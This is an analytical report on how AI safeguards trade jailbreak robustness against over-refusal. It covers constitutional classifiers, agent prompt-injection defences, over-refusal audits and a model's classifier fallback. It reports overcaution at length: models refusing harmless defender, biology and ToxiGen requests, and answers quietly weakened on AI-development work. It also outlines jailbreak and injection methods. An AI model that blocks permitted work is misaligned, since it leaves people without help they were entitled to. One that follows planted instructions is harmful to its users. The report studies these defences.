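1. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category in the rules, harmless as well as harmful.
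2. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and dressing them up as known jailbreaks.
3. They add machine-written attacks and a stock of ordinary questions from contractors.
4. They fine-tune a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

The harmless categories are there to limit over-refusal, as in refusal training.

Sharma and colleagues placed one classifier before the model to check the prompt and another after it to check the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. The user may already have seen something harmful by then, which happened in 1.17% of the attacks in one test.

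### The 2025 system

The first prototype was robust to jailbreaks but refused too much traffic to be usable. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

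For the next version, the researchers wrote many more harmless rules, used a smaller model as the classifier and reset the thresholds to catch the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the false alarm rate to rise by at most 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Like Kira and colleagues with their place-recognition models, they limited the side effects before choosing the operating point.

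This version covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 machine-generated attacks, it lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost by 23.7%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the false alarm rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The 0.38-point increase therefore applies only to the chemical weapons version, not to protection against all these weapons.

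The 86% also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. On a sample of prompts from the human testers, attacks succeeded only about 14% of the time without classifiers, because many testers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the prototype. The prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

Anthropic then opened a version focused on chemical weapons to the public for a week. Four participants passed all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

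### Cost and refusals as the components change

Further testing at Anthropic found two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could split a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the design in three stages to fix these weaknesses and reduce its cost.

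The first change was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. The second was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. Because the small classifier doesn't block anything, its false alarms use extra computing time but don't annoy users.

The third change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses the activations that the guarded model has already computed. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 20,000 times less computation per token than running a separate classifier with 4 billion. Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the system averages them over recent tokens. If the average crosses a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a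 second-stage classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

These are the results for all four systems:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the last-generation classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
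| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system (probe and second-stage classifier) | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

The exchange classifier nearly halved refusals but cost 50% more to run. The cascade was better than the exchange classifier on all three measures, though only slightly on two. Adding the probe made the system about eight times cheaper but raised refusals from 360 to 500 per million queries. Cunningham and colleagues say the production system has the best trade-off, but a company that cared most about reducing refusals could reasonably prefer the cascade. Of the four systems, only these two are on the Pareto front.

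The systems in the table differ in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of any one component. The last-generation classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cascade also used newer classifiers and more efficient software. Cunningham and colleagues credit a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier alone, so the cascade itself probably accounts for only about a factor of two. They also changed the bounty and half of the test questions before testing the last two systems.

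The figures in the robustness column are based on few discoveries. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system and one in 198,000 queries to the production system, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the 14 discoveries fell at random across the queries, the production system would have had one or none about 15% of the time. The gain in robustness might therefore be due to chance, though the drop in computation is far too large to be.

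### What 0.38% and 23.7% measure

Sharma and colleagues (2025) added classifiers to a model that already refused some requests and measured how much refusals rose. The rise was 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in their sample of 5,000, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues cite the figure as "a refusal rate of 0.38%", but it is the increase over the unguarded model's refusal rate, not the guarded system's total rate.

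The 0.05% is the share of all production queries that the newer system flagged, whether harmful or not. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the 2026 work, describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. The first description may be close to the truth, since harmful queries are rare and most of the flagged ones were probably harmless. The second is harder to defend because it compares 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%. The 2026 paper measured a rate of 0.073% for last-generation classifiers, which makes the drop about 32%. The 2025 figure also counts conversations, while the 2026 figure counts queries, and one conversation can contain many queries.

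Cunningham and colleagues are also inconsistent about how they measured the 0.05%. Their text describes a month of shadow deployment, in which a classifier normally scores real traffic without blocking it, but a figure caption describes refusals in the first week after deployment.

The computing figures have different baselines. The 23.7% overhead is relative to the cost of running the guarded model. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from the average length of 1,000 real exchanges and Anthropic's prices per token, so it doesn't measure delay. The average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so the input classifier read 97% of the text. A product with shorter prompts would have a different overhead.

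The 3.5% in the table is relative to the last-generation classifiers. Anthropic puts the overhead relative to the model itself at roughly 1%, but that figure is for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would probably be higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cheaper model that the system actually guarded. The "40x" saving in the 2026 paper's abstract is measured against the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. The saving against the last-generation classifiers is about 29-fold.

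Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so none of these averages describes the effect on chemists. Cunningham and colleagues say that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than external classifiers did, but the table comparing their four systems has only the average.

### Protecting agents from planted instructions

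An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or payments, so an indirect prompt injection can make it send money to an attacker. Most recent studies use AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications for banking, travel, office work and messaging, with 97 user tasks and planted instructions. AgentDojo measures both how many harmless tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

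The simplest defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks text from tools as untrusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. Filters such as PIGuard and ProtectAI are classifiers that screen tool results before the agent reads them. Other defences limit what the agent can do. Progent controls which tools the agent may use and updates these permissions as the agent works. DRIFT makes a plan and checks any departure from it.

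CaMeL separates trusted instructions from untrusted data most strictly. If a user asks an agent to send the March invoice to the company's accountant, a privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the address and sends the email. A second, quarantined model reads the documents but can't use tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. An instruction planted in a document can't add a step to the program. It could change the address that the quarantined model extracts, but the policy can block the email because the address came from an untrusted document.

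Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences themselves in *AutoDojo* and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest drop in completed harmless tasks on four of five models.

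The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced completed harmless tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed text that the agent needed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT lowered task completion by about a third, from 70.2% to 45.6%. Without any defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against that model only 0.3% of the time, so DRIFT could prevent very few successful attacks on this test.

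Ma and colleagues also had an automated attacker rewrite the planted text, using only information about which attempts had worked. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT. PIGuard did worst when the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. Attacks then succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the whole task. A filter that looks for instructions has little basis for flagging planted ones when the document is supposed to contain instructions.

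A better filter can interfere much less with an agent's tasks. *CT0* (2026) compares several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks and obeyed the attacker in 16 of 64 attacked runs. One guard reduced successful attacks to 4 but also reduced completed tasks to 13. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

Some benchmarks also count the tasks an agent completes during an attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 60.9% of AgentDojo tasks under attack without a defence and 32.0% with an injection detector. AgentDojo's count is flawed because some planted instructions overwrite information the task needs, such as the details of a bill, so no agent could complete those tasks however well it resisted the attack.

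### A harder test for agents

AgentDojo is also kind to defences that plan ahead, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require this. Every task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a web page that tells the customer to log in before paying. These are the results for GPT-4o:

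| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter (hides tools that seem unnecessary) | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
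| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the low attack rates come from agents that hardly did anything. CaMeL's score of zero is very weak evidence that it is secure, since an agent that is switched off would get the same score. CaMeL fixes its program before reading any documents, so it can't handle a task whose next step depends on what they contain. DRIFT is the only defence here that stopped nearly all attacks and kept a substantial share of the useful work, but it still lost over 40% of the tasks that GPT-4o could otherwise complete.

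PromptGuard 2 shows why both task columns are necessary. It doesn't seem to reduce task performance without an attack, but when it detects one, it discards the whole tool result, including the parts the agent needs.

Li and colleagues think training is a more practical approach. Without an attack, Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and the original Llama completed 10.0%. Their attack success rates were 9.0% and 11.9%, respectively. Training against attacks seems unlikely to make an agent five times as capable, so the original model may have had some other trouble with the test, such as the format for calling tools.

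The test setup probably affected other results. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise stopped and waited. A real product could let the agent ask before paying a bill, which would prevent some attacks but take up some of the user's time.

### Who ran the tests

Anthropic built both generations of its classifiers, chose the forbidden questions, designed the grading and measured the refusals. It also paid outsiders to attack the systems, which is better than doing all the testing itself, but the results depended on who took part. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from the two-stage cascade. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

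The university studies aren't fully independent either. Hao Li led the work on *AgentDyn* and on two of the defences it tests, PIGuard and DRIFT. Xinhang Ma led the work on *AutoDojo* and on ROPE, one of the ten defences in that comparison. PIGuard did very badly on Li's benchmark, which is some reassurance, but DRIFT did best among the defences that restrict an agent's actions.

All these measurements describe particular settings. Cunningham and colleagues set both the last-generation and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, yet one refused almost twice as many queries as the other on production traffic. A developer can also move the threshold or rewrite the rules after publishing the results, without changing the model's name or weights. Anthropic presents this flexibility as an advantage because it allows a quick response to new attacks. But the 0.05% figure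 can also go out of date without a new model release, so a trade-off record for a filter needs to include the version of the rules, the thresholds and the dates of the traffic.

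## Measurements on released language models

Outsiders can test a released language model without its developer's help, so their results are more independent than the developer's own. However, they usually have no undefended version of the model for comparison. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a partial exception. Testers could see when a safety classifier had passed a request to a weaker model, and could score the results with and without those requests.

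### Over-refusal across 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models. They measured each model's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refused, and its harmful compliance rate, the share of toxic requests it answered unsafely. They report that over-refusal on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and that the correlation between the two rates was close to zero (−0.032). Models that refused more harmless requests therefore did not reliably give fewer unsafe answers.

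Some of the results were as follows:

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused | Toxic OR-Bench requests answered unsafely | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 3.78% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% | 0.00% |

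Airavata shows that a model can refuse many requests and still be unsafe, while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both safety and over-refusal. Airavata's over-refusal rate ranged from about 40% on OR-Bench to under 2% on XSTest.

The correlation is less convincing. The appendix lists 22 models, not 21, with over-refusal rates as low as 0.04%. More importantly, the near-zero result depends on including Airavata. Recalculating from the appendix's OR-Bench figures gives a correlation of −0.02 for all 22 models and −0.38 without Airavata. With so few models, −0.38 could be due to chance, but a trade-off would also produce a negative correlation.

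Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, whose scores correlated almost perfectly for over-refusal (0.990) but weakly for harmful compliance (0.356). On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and neutral statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Random errors in the over-refusal or harmful compliance rates push the correlation between the two towards zero, so noise may hide part of any relationship.

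Even a perfect correlation between models couldn't show what hardening does to one model. Suppose developer A can either refuse 1% of harmless requests and answer 8% of harmful ones, or refuse 4% and answer 2%. Developer B has a worse training method and can either refuse 4% and answer 20%, or refuse 12% and answer 8%. For both, hardening the model means refusing more harmless requests. If A picks its looser option and B its stricter one, an outsider sees two models that answer 8% of harmful requests, with B's refusing twelve times as many harmless ones. B's extra refusals would seem to have gained nothing, even though B's stricter option cut harmful answers from 20% to 8%.

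The two-thirds drop in over-refusal from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B isn't clear evidence either, because two releases from the same developer can differ in more than their hardening.

The audit gives good evidence that over-refusal varies by subject. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 11.52% of those about Latino people and 16.32% of those about Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

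### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

A user's occupation can matter as much as the subject of the request. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post from the AI company Scale, describes 2,390 exchanges from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Language models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which came from defenders.

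The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to break into), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis. Campbell attributes the differences mainly to vocabulary. Requests with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the student had explained that the work was defensive.

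Stating that a request was authorised seems to have made refusal more likely. When the researchers removed statements of authorisation from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The post doesn't explain why the rate started at 21.8% rather than 100%, given that models had already refused these requests. Ignoring such statements is reasonable, since an attacker can type them too, but treating them as a sign of danger is harder to defend.

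Campbell doesn't name the models or compare them with versions that had less safety training, so the study can't show how many refusals hardening caused. It also doesn't measure how often the same models helped attackers.

### One set of weights, two products

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safety classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, and Anthropic had lifted its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the subjects that Fable's new classifiers looked for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers) and frontier AI development.

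If a classifier for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation flagged a request to Fable in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. API customers got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

Anthropic reported strong protection in return. An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and another tester found that Fable complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the tester used 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

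Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and said that some of the blocked requests would be harmless. Most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to help detect new attacks.

An average fallback rate of 5% could mean that every user gets a fallback in one session out of twenty, or that one user in twenty gets one in every session. A biologist's experience of the product would be very different in these two cases.

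### A small average and a large loss

The outside test results look much more like the second case. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Anthropic's estimate could still be right, because it counts sessions rather than tasks and few ordinary users ask so many science questions. Artificial Analysis had tested Fable before release in support of Anthropic, so its figures are not fully independent.

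Vals AI, another testing company, also let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives 75.15% on its overall index and 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI also published scores that counted each refusal as a failure. The overall index then fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. (The article and Vals AI's page differ by 0.01 points on the first index score.)

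The loss was therefore 0.22 points overall but 37.6 points on science questions. At least 37.6% of the GPQA questions must have gone to Opus 4.8, because the lost points came from questions that Opus had answered correctly.

What a scientist loses depends on whether fallback is enabled. An API customer without fallback gets no answer to blocked questions, as reflected in the 55.56% score. With fallback, the customer gets the performance measured by the 93.18% score, and the loss is the difference between that score and what the same weights would score without classifiers. Vals AI couldn't measure this difference because Mythos wasn't publicly available.

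Anthropic reports that Fable scored about as well as Mythos when the classifiers didn't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they did. On the coding test Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, according to a company figure reported by Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog. The blog also says Fable was only slightly behind Mythos on nearly all the coding tests. Fallback therefore seems to preserve most of the model's usefulness on coding tasks.

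It worked less well on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. The combined score was 22.0%, below GPT-5.5's 24.0%. A combined score of 22.0% implies that Opus took over about 15% of the tasks; at 35%, the score would have been 21.0%. The article's figures may therefore come from two different ways of counting. The tasks Opus took over may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

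A small, unreviewed test on the website seconds0 used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set. Fable's classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered every one. The classifier blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, 11 of 15 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology. With only 15 questions per subject, the test can't establish that high-school biology is blocked more often than virology, but it does show that the classifier blocked far more than dangerous research.

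The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because, under the retention rule, Anthropic would have kept copies of the foundation's private questions.

### Limits that users could not see

When Fable launched, its safeguards for AI development, unlike the others, made it less effective at a task without telling the user. They applied to requests that seemed to involve building a frontier language model. The original system card, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

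Those small percentages could still represent a large share of the affected organisations' requests. If these organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their requests. They probably used Claude more heavily than other customers, which would make the share lower.

Anthropic's reason for the restriction was that Fable might speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks but lacked comparable safeguards. The restriction was aimed more at competitors than at jailbreaks, so it only partly counts as adversarial hardening. Outsiders had no good way to measure how much it reduced Fable's performance. If Fable wrote poor training code, a researcher couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had limited it. The researcher's own benchmarks would have had the same problem.

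Users objected, and Anthropic changed its approach within days. It told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The system card's changelog for 11 June records that flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model. The restriction remained, but users and testers could count how often it applied.

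### The suspension and the stricter classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

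Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the bypass was. The company found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique only unlocked routine defensive work.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The post includes no figure for the increase in false alarms, so readers can't judge whether the tradeoff was reasonable.

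If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the new classifier added little real security, because anyone could get the same help from a weaker model. It may still have been worthwhile if it helped to end the suspension. In that case, blocking a programmer's debugging request did more to reassure the government than to protect against attackers. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

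### The argument about the safety margin

Anthropic says it gave Fable a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users, partly because classifiers make mistakes. If a classifier's boundary lies exactly where danger begins, every request it misses is dangerous. With a margin, an attacker who fools the classifier slightly gets something harmless, such as a routine code check, and has to fool it much more thoroughly to get anything useful. Anthropic classes all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

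The possible harms are also very unequal. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a capable model, while a missed request could help someone build a biological weapon. Skilled attackers can disguise weapons work as ordinary research, and the two sometimes look alike even without disguise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

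Critics can reply that the margin harms the people the safeguards should help. Campbell, who wrote before Fable's release, argues that defenders who rely on hardened models respond to incidents more slowly, while attackers face no equivalent constraint. Anthropic's own tests showed that the vulnerability-finding it blocked in June was available from many other models, which strengthens the point. Blocking it would hinder a defender who uses Fable at work but have little effect on a criminal who can pick any model.

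The results from Vals AI and seconds0 suggest that the margin extended far beyond requests that anyone could reasonably mistake for weapons research. Customers also can't easily know what they are buying. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score measured without the classifiers describes a model the public can't use, and that a score measured with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

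The two sides agree on some of the facts. In a July explanation of the cyber safeguards, Anthropic classes debugging, log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, and says that blocks on such requests are probably false alarms. It also says that Fable blocks a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, though Anthropic doesn't consider these requests highly concerning.

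Anthropic's argument for launching with a wide margin is good if the only alternative was to withhold the model, but it doesn't show how wide the margin should have been. Judging that requires knowing how many dangerous requests the extra width caught and how many harmless ones it blocked, and Anthropic's explanations include neither number. The critics' case is strongest in cybersecurity, where other models offered the same help. It is weaker in biology, because Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable could give a malicious researcher help unavailable elsewhere.

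### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users would see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork.

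This supports both the critics' claim that much of the original blocking was unnecessary and Anthropic's claim that it needed time to narrow the classifier. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no rate of missed requests before or after the update. If that rate stayed the same, the classifier became more accurate, but if it rose, Anthropic gave up some protection for convenience, which might also be sensible.

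The improvement was also uneven. The update removed 85% of biology fallbacks, but Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so a virologist might have noticed no change. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again as two forms of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes several changes to the cyber safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, because defenders usually have the source. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work without the source. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, but it expected significantly fewer false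 alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It still expected Fable 5.1's safeguards to trigger more often than Opus 5's.

Fable users get almost none of the new model's improvement on cyber work. The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's performance on them as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. In one test, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. The gap between the two forms is deliberate because Anthropic wants to keep the ability to write exploits from the public, but the same gap on a debugging test would be an unwanted loss of ability.

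Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again gives scores with fallback and scores that count every task involving fallback as a failure. The first two rows below repeat the Fable 5 results for comparison.

| Model and test | Fallback answers counted | Fallback scored as failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | −0.22 points |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | −37.62 points |
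| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | −1.02 points |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | −0.96 points |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | −5.99 points |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | −12.21 points |

The two models' scores on the Vals Index are so far apart that Vals AI probably changed its tests between evaluating them. The larger difference on the index therefore doesn't show that the newer classifiers are stricter.

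On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 still fell back to another model for help on 195 of 262 tasks (74.43%). The percentages imply that it solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%) and 32 of the 195 with fallback (16%). The tasks that triggered the classifiers may have been harder, so fallback may not explain the whole difference.

On Terminal-Bench, fallback affected 23 of 267 tasks, or 8.6%, compared with the 20.9% of attempts that Anthropic reported for Fable 5. The lower rate is consistent with Anthropic's expectation of fewer false alarms, but it is weak evidence because different organisations ran the two tests and some of the blocks may have been correct.

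Artificial Analysis, which again tested the model before release in support of Anthropic, found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens on its index. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8%, which was a share of tasks. A long task with one short fallback answer counts as a whole task in the task share but adds very little to the token share.

Results also vary with the software around the model. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, ran Fable 5.1 on SpatialBench-Verified, one of its biology tests. The model refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's own Claude Code. A company that measured over-refusal in one program and deployed the model in another could misjudge the rate by a factor of about three.

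Professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. By September, a verification programme for life scientists was giving approved users a Mythos model with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1 to a similar programme for cybersecurity. These programmes could remove much of the loss for the worst-affected groups, but only for applicants Anthropic accepts. A student or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a drug company.

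### Fallback and the behaviour of the weaker model

Fallback to another model can also affect how well the system behaves. Anthropic repeated its automated behavioural audit of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with the classifiers switched on. Other AI models conducted about 720 investigations of each system, testing for problems such as deception and willingness to help with misuse. When Fable's classifiers blocked a request, Opus 4.8 continued the conversation if the request was about cyber, and Opus 5 did so if it was about biology or AI development. Mythos ran without cyber classifiers, and its other classifiers could block an answer but not switch models.

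Anthropic found that falling back to a replacement model made several scores slightly worse because the replacement was less aligned (somewhat more likely to behave in ways its developer didn't intend). Anthropic adds that the replacement was also less capable of giving dangerous help, and that scores this low mostly reflect a willingness to give slight assistance. Mythos scored slightly worse on forbidden cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributes to the model's lack of cyber classifiers.

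The two systems differed both in their classifiers and in what happened after a block, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of fallback. Anthropic could isolate it by running Fable twice with the same classifiers, once with fallback and once with refusals. An approver should want that result because a developer who chooses fallback to spare users a refusal also chooses which model handles the most suspicious conversations.

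## What developers publish about the trade-off

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which is more than 200 pages long, reports how much the company's filters reduce prompt injection, but its section on prompt injection gives no figure for how often those filters interrupt harmless work. When a published document omits a figure, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer never measured it or measured it and kept it private.

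The card includes some direct evidence of how Anthropic selects what to publish. The company had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 rated the draft accurate but questioned the selection. Anthropic had internally grouped one incident in the card with two similar ones that the card covers only in aggregate. The company replied that it needed approval from outside partners to describe those two and considered them less concerning. A review by the developer's own model is hardly independent, but few developers publish even this much about what they omit.

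### From model cards to risk reports

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model. Their template covers the model's version, intended uses, decision thresholds, the uncertainty of its results, and separate results for different groups of people. Developers of large language models later began to publish system cards, which also cover the filters and instructions around a model.

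Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, a risk report every three to six months, and standalone reports on particular problems, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The published version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted and includes a section on the scope of the redactions.

Anthropic reports its classifiers' over-refusal rate in the system card, their computing overhead in a research paper, and the 85% drop in biology fallbacks in a blog post. These figures describe different models on different dates, so a reader can't combine them into one account of the trade-off.

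Disclosures in long documents are also easy to miss. Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development in the model's 319-page system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credited another reader, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to the passage.

### Over-refusal without the filters

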